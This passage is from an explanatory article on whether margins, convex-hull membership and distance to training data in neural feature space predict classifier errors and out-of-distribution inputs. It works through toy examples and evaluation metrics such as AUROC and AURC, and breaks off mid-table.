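# Geometric signatures of failure in neural representation space

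## How can an input be located inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. It works in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is that input's representation, or feature vector. Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of graph paper, a list of 2,048 numbers marks a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Nobody can draw such a space, but distance and direction still have exact meanings in it.

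Researchers have long hoped that an input's position in this space could help predict failures. The output may be more likely to be wrong or unsafe when the point lies near a border between classes, outside the region that the training examples cover, or far from all of them. This idea is appealing because the network computes the position anyway, and people can inspect it without knowing the right answer. Whether it works depends a good deal on what kind of failure they want to predict.

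### From an image to a predicted class

When ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, processes a photograph of a cat, its early layers turn the pixels into grids of numbers that respond to local patterns, and later layers combine these into coarser grids. According to *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses the network, the last block of layers produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, which an averaging step reduces to a single list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the feature vector at the penultimate layer, the last layer before the classifier's final linear step. Most of the distances used in this field are computed from feature vectors at this layer. Some other networks have shorter vectors, with 512 numbers in the smaller ResNet-18 and 768 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

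The final linear step turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) writes the logits as z = Wφ + b, where φ is the feature vector, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of constants, one per class. To get the score for "cat", the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in the cat row, adds up the products and adds the cat constant.

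Logits can be any size and any sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) gives the formula for ResNet-18, in which the probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. For example, if the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is "cat", and its probability of 0.84 is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual measure of a classifier's confidence. The probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, so this classifier would divide the full probability among cat, dog and fox even for a photograph of a bicycle.

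Researchers measure distances late in the network mostly because an input's position there has more to do with its class. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports training small linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of successive layers of ResNet-50. Over the last three blocks, the probes' error rate fell from 0.41 to 0.39 and then to 0.31. Pixels are a poorer guide to class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that two images can differ little pixel by pixel and still lie far apart in representation space.

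A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a separate vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Because the model has no single feature vector for a text, locating a prompt or an answer requires first choosing a layer and a token.

### Margin, convex hull and distance

Two dimensions are enough for a sketch. Imagine a network with only two features that separates cats from dogs. Its training set holds three cats, at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and three dogs, at (5, 2), (6, 1) and (6, 3). Let the logit for "cat" be 3.5 minus the first feature, and the logit for "dog" the first feature minus 3.5. The two scores tie wherever the first feature equals 3.5. That vertical line is the decision boundary, with "cat" on its left and "dog" on its right. Now three new inputs arrive:

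| New input | Feature vector | Margin | Inside the convex hull? | Distance to nearest training example | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3.4, 2) | 0.1 | yes | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| Q | (1, 3.1) | 2.5 | no | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| R | (1, 8) | 2.5 | no | 5.0 | 0.99 |

The margin is the distance from a point to the nearest decision boundary. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, defines it as the length of the smallest displacement that produces a tie between the predicted class and another class. At the penultimate layer, only a linear step remains, so the boundaries are flat and the margin between two classes is exactly the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight rows. For P, that is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. With many classes, the margin is the smallest of these values across all classes other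 than the predicted one.

A margin in input space measures how far the pixels must move before the prediction flips. It is much harder to compute because the boundary is curved and the space has very many dimensions, so researchers approximate it. Many papers also use "margin" for the difference between two output scores, which is not a distance. Mouton calls this difference the output margin to distinguish the two.

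The convex hull of the training features is the smallest convex region that contains them, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at the training points. For the six points here, that shape is a rectangle with corners at (1, 1), (6, 1), (6, 3) and (1, 3). P lies inside because it is a weighted average of the cat at (2, 2) and the dog at (5, 2), with weights of roughly 53% and 47%. It lies outside both the hull of the cats alone and the hull of the dogs alone, so whether P counts as inside depends on which training points form the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. They also warn against confusing this with the "interpolation regime", a term for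 models that fit their training data with zero loss.

Distance to the training data is the simplest of the three ideas. The table uses its simplest version, the straight-line distance to the nearest training example. Practical detectors more often use the distance to the k-th nearest example, or the distance to a class average in units of the data's spread.

These properties do not always go together, even in a toy example. Q is outside the hull but very close to a cat in the training set. P is inside the hull, in the empty middle. R is far from every other point, yet it has the same margin and confidence as Q because the second feature has no effect on the logits.

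The units are arbitrary too. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the weights of the final step by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes every margin and distance in the table ten times larger. Hull membership does not change. Mouton describes this problem for margins at hidden layers and a common remedy, which is to divide each margin by the square root of the features' total variance at that layer. Without a correction of this kind, comparing raw distances from different networks means little.

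### Kinds of failure

These numbers don't determine whether "cat" is the right answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) traces the errors of image classifiers to three sources. Some errors occur on images from the same distribution as the training set, perhaps because the image holds too little evidence or because the model fits the data badly.

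Other errors follow a covariate shift, in which the images look different but still belong to the training classes. An image may be blurred, come from another hospital's scanner, or show a breed that the training set lacked. The classifier may well still give the correct answer. Under a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, so every available answer is wrong and the classifier should reject the input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie.

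*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. For example, a driving system may encounter its first bicycle in daylight, or familiar objects at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that moving to a new operating domain can cause both shifts at once.

Unfamiliar inputs are generally called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data, but researchers use the term loosely. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because the right label is still "dog". Others would count it as OOD. Jaeger and colleagues think the question "what is an outlier?" has no objective answer under covariate shift, and they prefer to ask whether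 the classifier was wrong. A benchmark that asks only whether an image is an outlier rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, and penalizes it for flagging that image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes methods that equate a large feature distance or high uncertainty with being OOD.

Describing the outputs of language models requires two further categories, false statements and harmful outputs. A false statement does not match the facts, and it can follow an ordinary prompt, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A harmful output injures someone or helps someone to do so. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful even though they are true, while the wrong year for an obscure treaty is usually harmless. A very strange prompt may also get a reply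 that is both true and safe. A test of a detector therefore needs separate labels for whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the answer is wrong and whether the output is harmful.

### From a score to a detector

A margin or distance is a score, which becomes a detector when someone picks a threshold and flags every input on the far side of it. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it flags the input and abstains, either giving no answer or calling a human. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those.

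Jaeger and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on held-out data to meet a practical target, such as filtering out 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors. They tested this with a target error rate of 15% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The threshold met this target on new images from the same distribution, but errors began to exceed it on corrupted images. This matters because unusual inputs are a large part of the reason for wanting a detector.

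Any single threshold has to be chosen, so benchmarks mostly use measures that cover all possible thresholds. Suppose model A makes six predictions. Sorted from most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, and wrong.

**AUROC** is the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Here the positives are errors, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), and the score is lack of confidence. Suppose six answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the errors are in fourth and sixth place. Pairing each of the two errors with each of the four right answers makes eight pairs. The error in sixth place scores higher than all four right answers, and the error in fourth place scores higher than all but the one in fifth. The error scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is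 chance.

**The false-positive rate at 95% detection** is the share of negatives that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the positives. With only two errors, the detector has to catch both. It must flag places four to six, which include one of the four right answers, so the rate is 25%. Papers disagree on which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its figure is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. If right answers are treated as positive for model A's predictions, the detector must accept all four. It then also accepts one of the two errors, so the rate becomes 50%.

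**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, also depends on the error rate itself. To compute it, we accept only the most confident prediction, then the top two, and so on, and record the error rate each time. Here the rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3. The finite-sample version in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) is the average of these rates, 0.131. Lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues instead join the points with straight lines, which gives slightly different values, and many papers multiply the result by 1,000.

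Now let a model B get five of six right, with its one error in fifth place.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 6 | 0.875 | 0.131 | 0.042 |
| Model A with a perfect ranking | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 of 6 | 0.800 | 0.061 | 0.033 |

Model B ranks its errors less well than model A, yet its AURC is less than half as large. Even if model A ranked its errors perfectly, its AURC would still be higher than model B's, because its two errors would still count in the average. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, makes the general point that a model with a high error rate has a high AURC however well its scores separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

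The usual correction is excess AURC, which is the model's AURC minus the best AURC possible at its accuracy. Shin and Kim use it as their main measure for this reason. But excess AURC still varies with accuracy, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) note in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, and it still favours model B in the table.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that AURC is a safer measure than AUROC, at least for methods that alter the classifier's training. Such a method can damage the classifier so that it makes more errors that are easy to detect, and then get a high AUROC for detecting them, so they want the measure to include accuracy. But AURC can also mislead someone who needs a minimum accuracy on accepted images. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares two ImageNet classifiers,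 EfficientNet-V2 and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2 has the better accuracy and AURC, yet no threshold brings its accuracy on accepted images above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds that level at every coverage below half.

AURC also weights confident mistakes heavily. When six predictions are ranked by confidence, an error at the top adds about fifteen times as much to the score as an error at the bottom. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, Traub and colleagues found a case in which AURC gave a better score to the method with both lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. This happened because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

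As normally used, all these measures weight errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that swapping a minor error with a serious one at a different rank does not change AURC. For example, a language model that is confidently wrong about a drug dose and hesitantly wrong about a film's release date gets the same AURC as one that makes the same two errors with the confidence levels swapped.

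## Do errors lie near decision boundaries?

If a classifier scores "cat" only just above "dog", a slightly different photograph could have changed its prediction to "dog". We might expect many of its mistakes to lie this close to a decision boundary. To check, researchers compare the margins of right and wrong predictions, which are their distances to the boundary, either at the penultimate layer or in pixel space.

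### The distance formula

The rule given earlier for the margin at the penultimate layer follows from a little geometry. Take a feature vector h and two classes, a and b, with weight rows w_a and w_b and constants b_a and b_b. The gap between their logits is (w_a − w_b)·h + b_a − b_b. It is zero on the boundary, which is a flat surface at right angles to the vector w_a − w_b. The shortest route from h to the boundary therefore runs along that vector. Each unit of distance travelled that way changes the gap by ‖w_a − w_b‖, the vector's length, so the distance is

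|(w_a − w_b)·h + b_a − b_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

With many classes, this gives one distance from the predicted class to each of the others. Liu and Qin (2024) prove in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* that the smallest of these distances is exact. For the other classes the formula gives only a lower bound, because "dog" may outscore both "cat" and "fox" at the point where those two tie. In their tests the relative error was under 1.5%. The calculation also adds almost no time, since the network has already computed the logits. A CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without it, whereas finding the same distance by iterative optimization took 992 milliseconds.

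The logit gaps also determine the MSP. If g_j is the gap between the predicted class and class j, then the MSP is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j)), where the sum is over the other classes. With two classes there is only one gap, so ranking inputs by margin, gap or MSP gives the same order. Point P in the earlier cat-and-dog sketch has a gap of 0.2, so its MSP is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55.

With three classes, ranking inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP) can give a different order from ranking them by their smallest logit gap. Suppose one input's top logit exceeds each of the other two by 2, while another's exceeds them by 1.9 and 10. The first input has the larger smallest gap, but its MSP is only 0.79, against 0.87 for the second, because it has two close competitors. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no predictions but gives the first input the higher MSP. Liang, Peng and Sun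 (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identify this sensitivity to scale as a weakness of softmax-based scores. They propose two scores based on margins in the raw logits and report that these were more reliable across a range of datasets and classifiers.

The margin is the logit gap divided by ‖w_a − w_b‖, which may not vary much in trained networks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, examined the final weights of several image classifiers and found that the rows had similar lengths and pointed in roughly evenly spaced directions. If that held exactly, the denominator would be the same for every pair of classes. The exceptions were related classes, such as breeds of dog, whose rows are more alike, so the same logit gap corresponds to a larger margin.

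### The shape of a class's region

The feature vectors that a classifier labels "cat" form that class's decision region. At the penultimate layer this region is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Let u and v be two feature vectors that the classifier labels "cat", and let m = λu + (1 − λ)v be a point between them, with λ between 0 and 1. The step from features to logits is linear, so each logit at m is the same weighted average of its values at u and v. The cat logit is larger than every other logit at both u and v, so it is also the largest at m, and the classifier labels m "cat" too.

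Liu and Qin describe these regions as non-convex in general, which is wrong for this layer, but their distance formula doesn't depend on that claim. The final weights alone determine a decision region, and it can extend without limit, so it is not the same as the convex hull of the training data.

The proof fails at earlier layers because the rest of the network is not linear. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity at different layers. They took pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, placed ten equally spaced points on the line between their representations at a given layer, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The convexity score is the share of these points that kept the same predicted class. In a pretrained model that recognizes human activities from wrist sensors, the score rose from about 80% at the first layer they measured to 100% at the last. In a language model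 sorting newsgroup posts by topic, it rose sharply over the second half of the network. They also found a good deal of convexity in models for images, speech and blood cells, and fine-tuning generally increased it.

Convexity is only weakly related to accuracy. Classes with more convex regions in the pretrained model tended to have higher recall after fine-tuning, but the correlation was just 0.24. A convex region can also contain separate clusters with empty space between them. Tětková and colleagues also traced paths from one data point to its near neighbours and measured the share of points along the way that belonged to the same predicted class. In the last layer of the pretrained blood-cell model, this share was 78.4%, even though the region was perfectly convex.

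### Measuring the margin in pixels

In input space the boundary is not flat, so the formula does not apply. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, divide this space into very many pieces. The network is linear within each piece, but the boundary bends from one piece to the next, and a class's region may be non-convex or even disconnected. Finding the exact nearest point on such a boundary is intractable for networks of practical size.

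Researchers therefore search for a small change that alters the prediction. DeepFool, a common method, treats the network as linear around the current image. It applies the same formula as above, with the gradients of the class scores in place of the weight rows, and moves the image to the boundary of this linear approximation. It repeats this until the prediction changes. The total displacement is an upper bound on the margin, because the search may have missed a smaller change that also alters the prediction.

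An image can have a large margin in feature space but a small one in pixel space. If the features respond steeply to some small pattern of pixels, a tiny change to the image may be enough to cross the decision boundary.

### How well do margins and confidence pick out errors?

Any such measure has to compete with MSP, which costs nothing extra. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established it as the standard baseline. They compared the MSP of right and wrong predictions on three image sets:

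| Test set | Error rate | AUROC for detecting errors | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The ranking is good, but the probabilities are misleading if read as the chance that an answer is correct. When the digit classifier was wrong, it still gave its answer an average probability of 86%. The baseline also worked on text, with an AUROC of 0.82 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles.

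In an early study of distance to the boundary, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. After each pass through the training data, they used DeepFool to estimate how far 1,000 random images were from the decision boundary. Misclassified images were on average significantly closer to it than correctly classified ones, even though the networks usually gave both groups high confidence. They suggested that this might help detect mistakes, but they did not test a detector.

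They attribute the gap to the training loss, which penalizes wrong answers, so each round of training pushes the boundary towards the images the network still gets wrong. Most images misclassified after one round had also been misclassified after the previous round, which fits this explanation. However, the gap also appeared on test images, which don't influence training. For those, a simpler explanation may be that an image with some evidence for each of two classes gets similar scores for both and is also easy to get wrong.

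A small margin on one image is different from a small average margin across a whole network. In these experiments, the average margin shrank after the first round of training, while the test error was still falling. Mouton found that in many cases a large average margin did not correlate strongly with a low error rate on new data.

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) build a detector from the input-space margin, which they call the robust radius. They measure a change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel value. To estimate the radius, they compute one gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each value to weaken the predicted class, and then search along that direction for the smallest step that changes the prediction. A faster version estimates the step from the slopes of the logits. On one CIFAR-10 network, the faster version processed 825 images per second, compared with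 952 for MSP and 18 for FAB, an established method for estimating the radius. Its AUROC was 0.957 and FAB's was 0.963, so the rough estimate was almost as useful as the careful one.

On a ResNet-18 with standard training, the median radius was 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ for correct predictions and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong ones, a roughly fivefold difference. But the two distributions overlap. The AUROC was 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a larger radius than a randomly chosen correct one about 17% of the time.

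### Can training move errors closer to the boundary?

Adversarial training seems an obvious way to improve on this. It replaces training images with slightly altered versions that the network finds harder, which pushes the boundary away from the data. Yan and Weng tried this, and also the reverse, in which the alterations make each image easier:

| Training of ResNet-18 | Median radius, correct (×10⁻⁴) | Median radius, wrong (×10⁻⁴) | AUROC |
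|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training made the typical radius nearly four times as large for correct predictions and about three times as large for wrong ones. Detection did not improve, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying every radius by the same factor would not change that order. Yan and Weng attribute the lack of improvement to both methods treating correctly and wrongly classified images alike.

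Their own method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), alters each training image according to whether the network currently classifies it correctly. If the classification is correct, RAT trains on a harder version of the image, which pushes the boundary away. If it is wrong, RAT trains on an easier version, so that the network incurs little penalty for a mistake that a tiny change would correct. RAT aims to keep the remaining errors close to the boundary and the correct predictions far from it. It adds the loss on these altered images to the ordinary training loss and needs no extra data.

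The table below gives the AUROC for detecting errors before and after RAT, using either MSP or the radius as the score.

| Dataset and network | Standard training, MSP | RAT, MSP | RAT, radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
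| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

RAT improved results in every row when the score was MSP, though only slightly on ImageNet. The evidence for the radius itself is weaker. It was clearly better than MSP on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly worse on AUROC and slightly better on AURC. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it did worse than MSP on a network with standard training. These results give little reason to replace MSP with the radius in a large classifier.

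The WideResNet-28 results are also a problem for the explanation of why RAT works. Ordinary adversarial training raised the radius detector's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, and even the reversed version reached 0.950. RAT reached 0.959, but its lead over adversarial training was smaller than the variation between runs, so treating the two groups differently added little. The finding that adversarial training leaves detection unchanged therefore holds for the ResNet-18 but not for this network.

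### Unfamiliar inputs also have small margins

Like misclassified images from familiar classes, OOD images (here, images from classes absent from the training data) can lie near decision boundaries. Liu and Qin measured distances at the penultimate layer and found that OOD images tended to lie closer to the boundaries than familiar images did. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier placed photographs of house numbers closer to its boundaries, on average, than photographs of its own ten classes.

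Pearce and colleagues suggest this happens because the last features of a deep network respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, such as ears or wheels. An unfamiliar image probably contains fewer of these cues, or odd combinations of them, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. The constants in the final step are usually small, so halving the length of the feature vector roughly halves every logit gap, which moves the point towards the boundaries and lowers its MSP. To test the idea, they trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently had features that resembled digits.

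Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, uses the distances from an image's feature vector to all the other classes' boundaries. Liu and Qin noticed that these distances grow as the feature vector moves away from the mean of the training features, for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. An unfamiliar image far from the mean can therefore have the same average distance to the boundaries as a familiar image near the mean. To correct for this, fDBD divides the average distance to the boundaries by the distance to the mean, and flags inputs with a low result.

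On ImageNet, fDBD had an average AUROC of 0.893 across four sets of unfamiliar images, against 0.820 for MSP. The correction helped most on images of textures, raising the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.921. Distance to the mean was close to chance by itself, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59. Using only the distance to the nearest boundary worked less well than averaging the distances to all of them, so part of fDBD's success comes from information that the margin leaves out.

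These AUROCs measure the detection of unfamiliar images, not of mistakes on familiar ones. Unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones both tend to lie near boundaries, so we cannot tell from a small margin alone whether an image is familiar but hard to classify or belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on.

Liang and colleagues argue that a system meant to avoid wrong answers should reject likely errors of every kind together, whether they occur on familiar images, on new classes, or on known classes that look different. A hospital that sends every doubtful scan to a doctor doesn't need to know which kind of error is likely, but an engineer does when deciding whether to add a new class or collect better images of the existing ones.

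### Confident errors

The most serious limit is that no threshold on MSP can separate wrong answers at 99% confidence from right answers at 99%. Under the MSP formula, a score of 0.99 requires a logit gap of at least 4.6 to every other class, however many classes there are, so both kinds of answer lie well away from every boundary at the penultimate layer. The feature-space margin is unlikely to separate them much better. In Pearce and colleagues' account, softmax confidence can flag only inputs in a band around the boundaries, whatever else may be strange about them.

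Margins in pixel space may help a little in detecting confident errors. Yan and Weng discarded predictions below a confidence cut-off and tested several error detectors on the rest. Every detector got worse as they raised the cut-off, but performance declined least for the robust radius, which is a margin in pixel space.

Some confident errors occur because the test image is mislabeled and the network is right. Others arise from the linear final step. In the cat-and-dog sketch, a new point at (17, 2) is 11 units from the nearest training example, nearly twice the greatest distance between any two training points. But its logit gap is 27, so the network labels it "dog" with a probability about two trillionths below 1. The final step only adds up weighted features, so moving further to the right always raises the confidence, even past 6, where the training data stop.

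Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the same thing happens in input space. A ReLU network has only a finite number of linear pieces, so when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one piece. There the logits are αVx + c, where V is a fixed table of weights and c is a list of constants. The gaps between the logits grow linearly with α, so the MSP approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are identical, which is almost always true in practice. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

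Radial basis function networks are an exception. Their scores fade with distance from stored examples, and Hein and colleagues also prove that they give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For ordinary networks, they suggest training the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images. In their experiments, this also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class designed to have a much higher probability than the original classes far from the training data.

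How much this matters for images is less clear. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly. Pearce and colleagues go further and argue that two-dimensional plots are misleading about how deep networks fail. They trained ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a score based on the density of training features.

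They attribute that difference of 4.2 points mainly to unfamiliar images landing in regions where the softmax is overconfident. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a training image have nearly the same feature vector. The second figure depends on the accuracy of their density estimate, so it may include some of that estimate's errors. But if two images share exactly the same feature vector, they also have the same margin, MSP and distance to the training data, so no detector that uses only those features can tell them apart.

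## Do test inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data?

The convex hull of the training examples in feature space marks the boundary between interpolation (inside the hull) and extrapolation (outside it). Balestriero and colleagues argue that in high-dimensional spaces practically every new input is a case of extrapolation, including the great majority that a good classifier gets right. If so, being outside the hull is not evidence that the classifier will get an input wrong.

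The "interpolation regime" means zero training error, which is a separate matter from whether test inputs fall inside the hull. A network can fit every training image perfectly and then receive only test images from outside their hull. A straight line fitted to noisy data may pass through none of the points, yet using it to make a prediction for an input between the smallest and largest training inputs is still interpolation in the hull sense.

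### Testing one point

Nobody can list the faces of a hull in hundreds of dimensions, but testing whether a single point lies inside is fairly cheap. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe the usual method, which is a linear program. Let the training points be x₁ to xₙ and the new point z. A solver looks for weights y₁ to yₙ such that

Σ yᵢxᵢ = z, Σ yᵢ = 1, and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

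The point z lies inside the hull if and only if such weights exist, since they make z a weighted average of training points. There is nothing to minimize, so any weights that meet the conditions are enough.

Barbiero and colleagues omit the condition yᵢ ≥ 0 from their printed version of the program. Without it, weights can be negative, and the program tests whether a point lies in the affine hull, the unbounded flat surface through the training points, rather than the convex hull. In the cat-and-dog sketch, the affine hull is the whole plane, so every point would pass.

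A flat surface can separate any point outside the hull from the training data, and finding such a surface proves that the point is outside. For example, point Q in the sketch, at (1, 3.1), is outside the hull. No training example has a second feature above 3, so no weighted average does either, and a horizontal line at 3.05 separates Q from all six examples.

The convex hull test stops being useful when there are more dimensions than examples. A hundred points span at most 99 dimensions, so in a 512-dimensional feature space their hull has no volume, and a new point will almost certainly fall outside it.

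### How much data would it take?

A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in at least one direction. Any combination of features counts as a direction, so there are far more ways to be extreme in a hundred dimensions than in two.

Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold training set size for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. In the theorem as printed, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and outside it if there are fewer. For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³, which is roughly ten million times the size of the ImageNet training set.

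"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" attributes its theorem about when a new point falls inside the hull of the training data to a 1988 paper by the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, but the original result answers a different question. It concerns convex position, which means that none of N random points in a ball lies inside the hull of the others. A single interior point among trillions breaks convex position, so convex position fails long before the hull fills much of the ball.

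The convex hull of N points drawn from a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume. Suppose the ball has radius 1, and let y be any point in the hull. Since y is a weighted average of the N points, at least one of them, x, extends at least as far as y in y's direction. It follows that y lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to x. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it takes up at most 1/2^d of the volume of the large one. There is one such ball for each of the N points, and together they contain the hull, which gives the bound.

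For d = 100, the printed theorem says that a new point becomes almost certain to fall inside the hull at 10¹³ points, but the chance at that number is therefore less than one in 10¹⁷. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) adds up such chances over all N points to bound the probability that any of them lies inside the hull of the rest. At the printed threshold this bound is 1/d², or one in 10,000, so ten trillion points in 100 dimensions are almost certainly all corners of their own hull.

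The correct threshold for a new point is far higher. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi prove in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (2019) that, for large d, the hull fills on average a fraction e^(−x) of the ball when the number of points is about (d/(2x))^(d/2). Filling half the ball requires x to be about 0.69, which for d = 100 means about 10⁹³ points.

The shape of the distribution matters a great deal, however. If the training points are random corners of a cube, the number needed to fill most of the cube grows only like 1.21^d, which is about 240 million for d = 100. For the ball, correcting the error in the printed theorem makes the case against interpolation much stronger than Balestriero and colleagues claimed. But we can't infer much about photographs from either result, because photographs are nothing like random points in a ball or cube.

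### Curved data and real images

One objection is that photographs may lie on a much lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside pixel space, since most random grids of pixels look like static. To test whether this helps, Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bent through spaces of increasing dimension. They used 500,000 random trials to estimate the chance that a new point from the curve would fall inside the hull. The amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. When they placed the data on a flat four-dimensional surface, adding dimensions around it did not change the amount needed.

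Test inputs can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data has low intrinsic dimension. A circle is one-dimensional, but no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it, so a new point on the circle is outside the hull however many training points there are. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat surface that contains the data.

For real images, they first reduced each image to either a central patch or a shrunken, blurred version, and varied the number of pixel values kept. As that number grew, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially, becoming negligible long before it reached the full image size. They then tested 512-dimensional feature vectors, and the table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull when they kept only 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen dimensions. The vectors came from ResNet-18s, either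 with random weights or trained on ImageNet, or from a random projection, which is a linear mapping of the pixels.

| Images | Features | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
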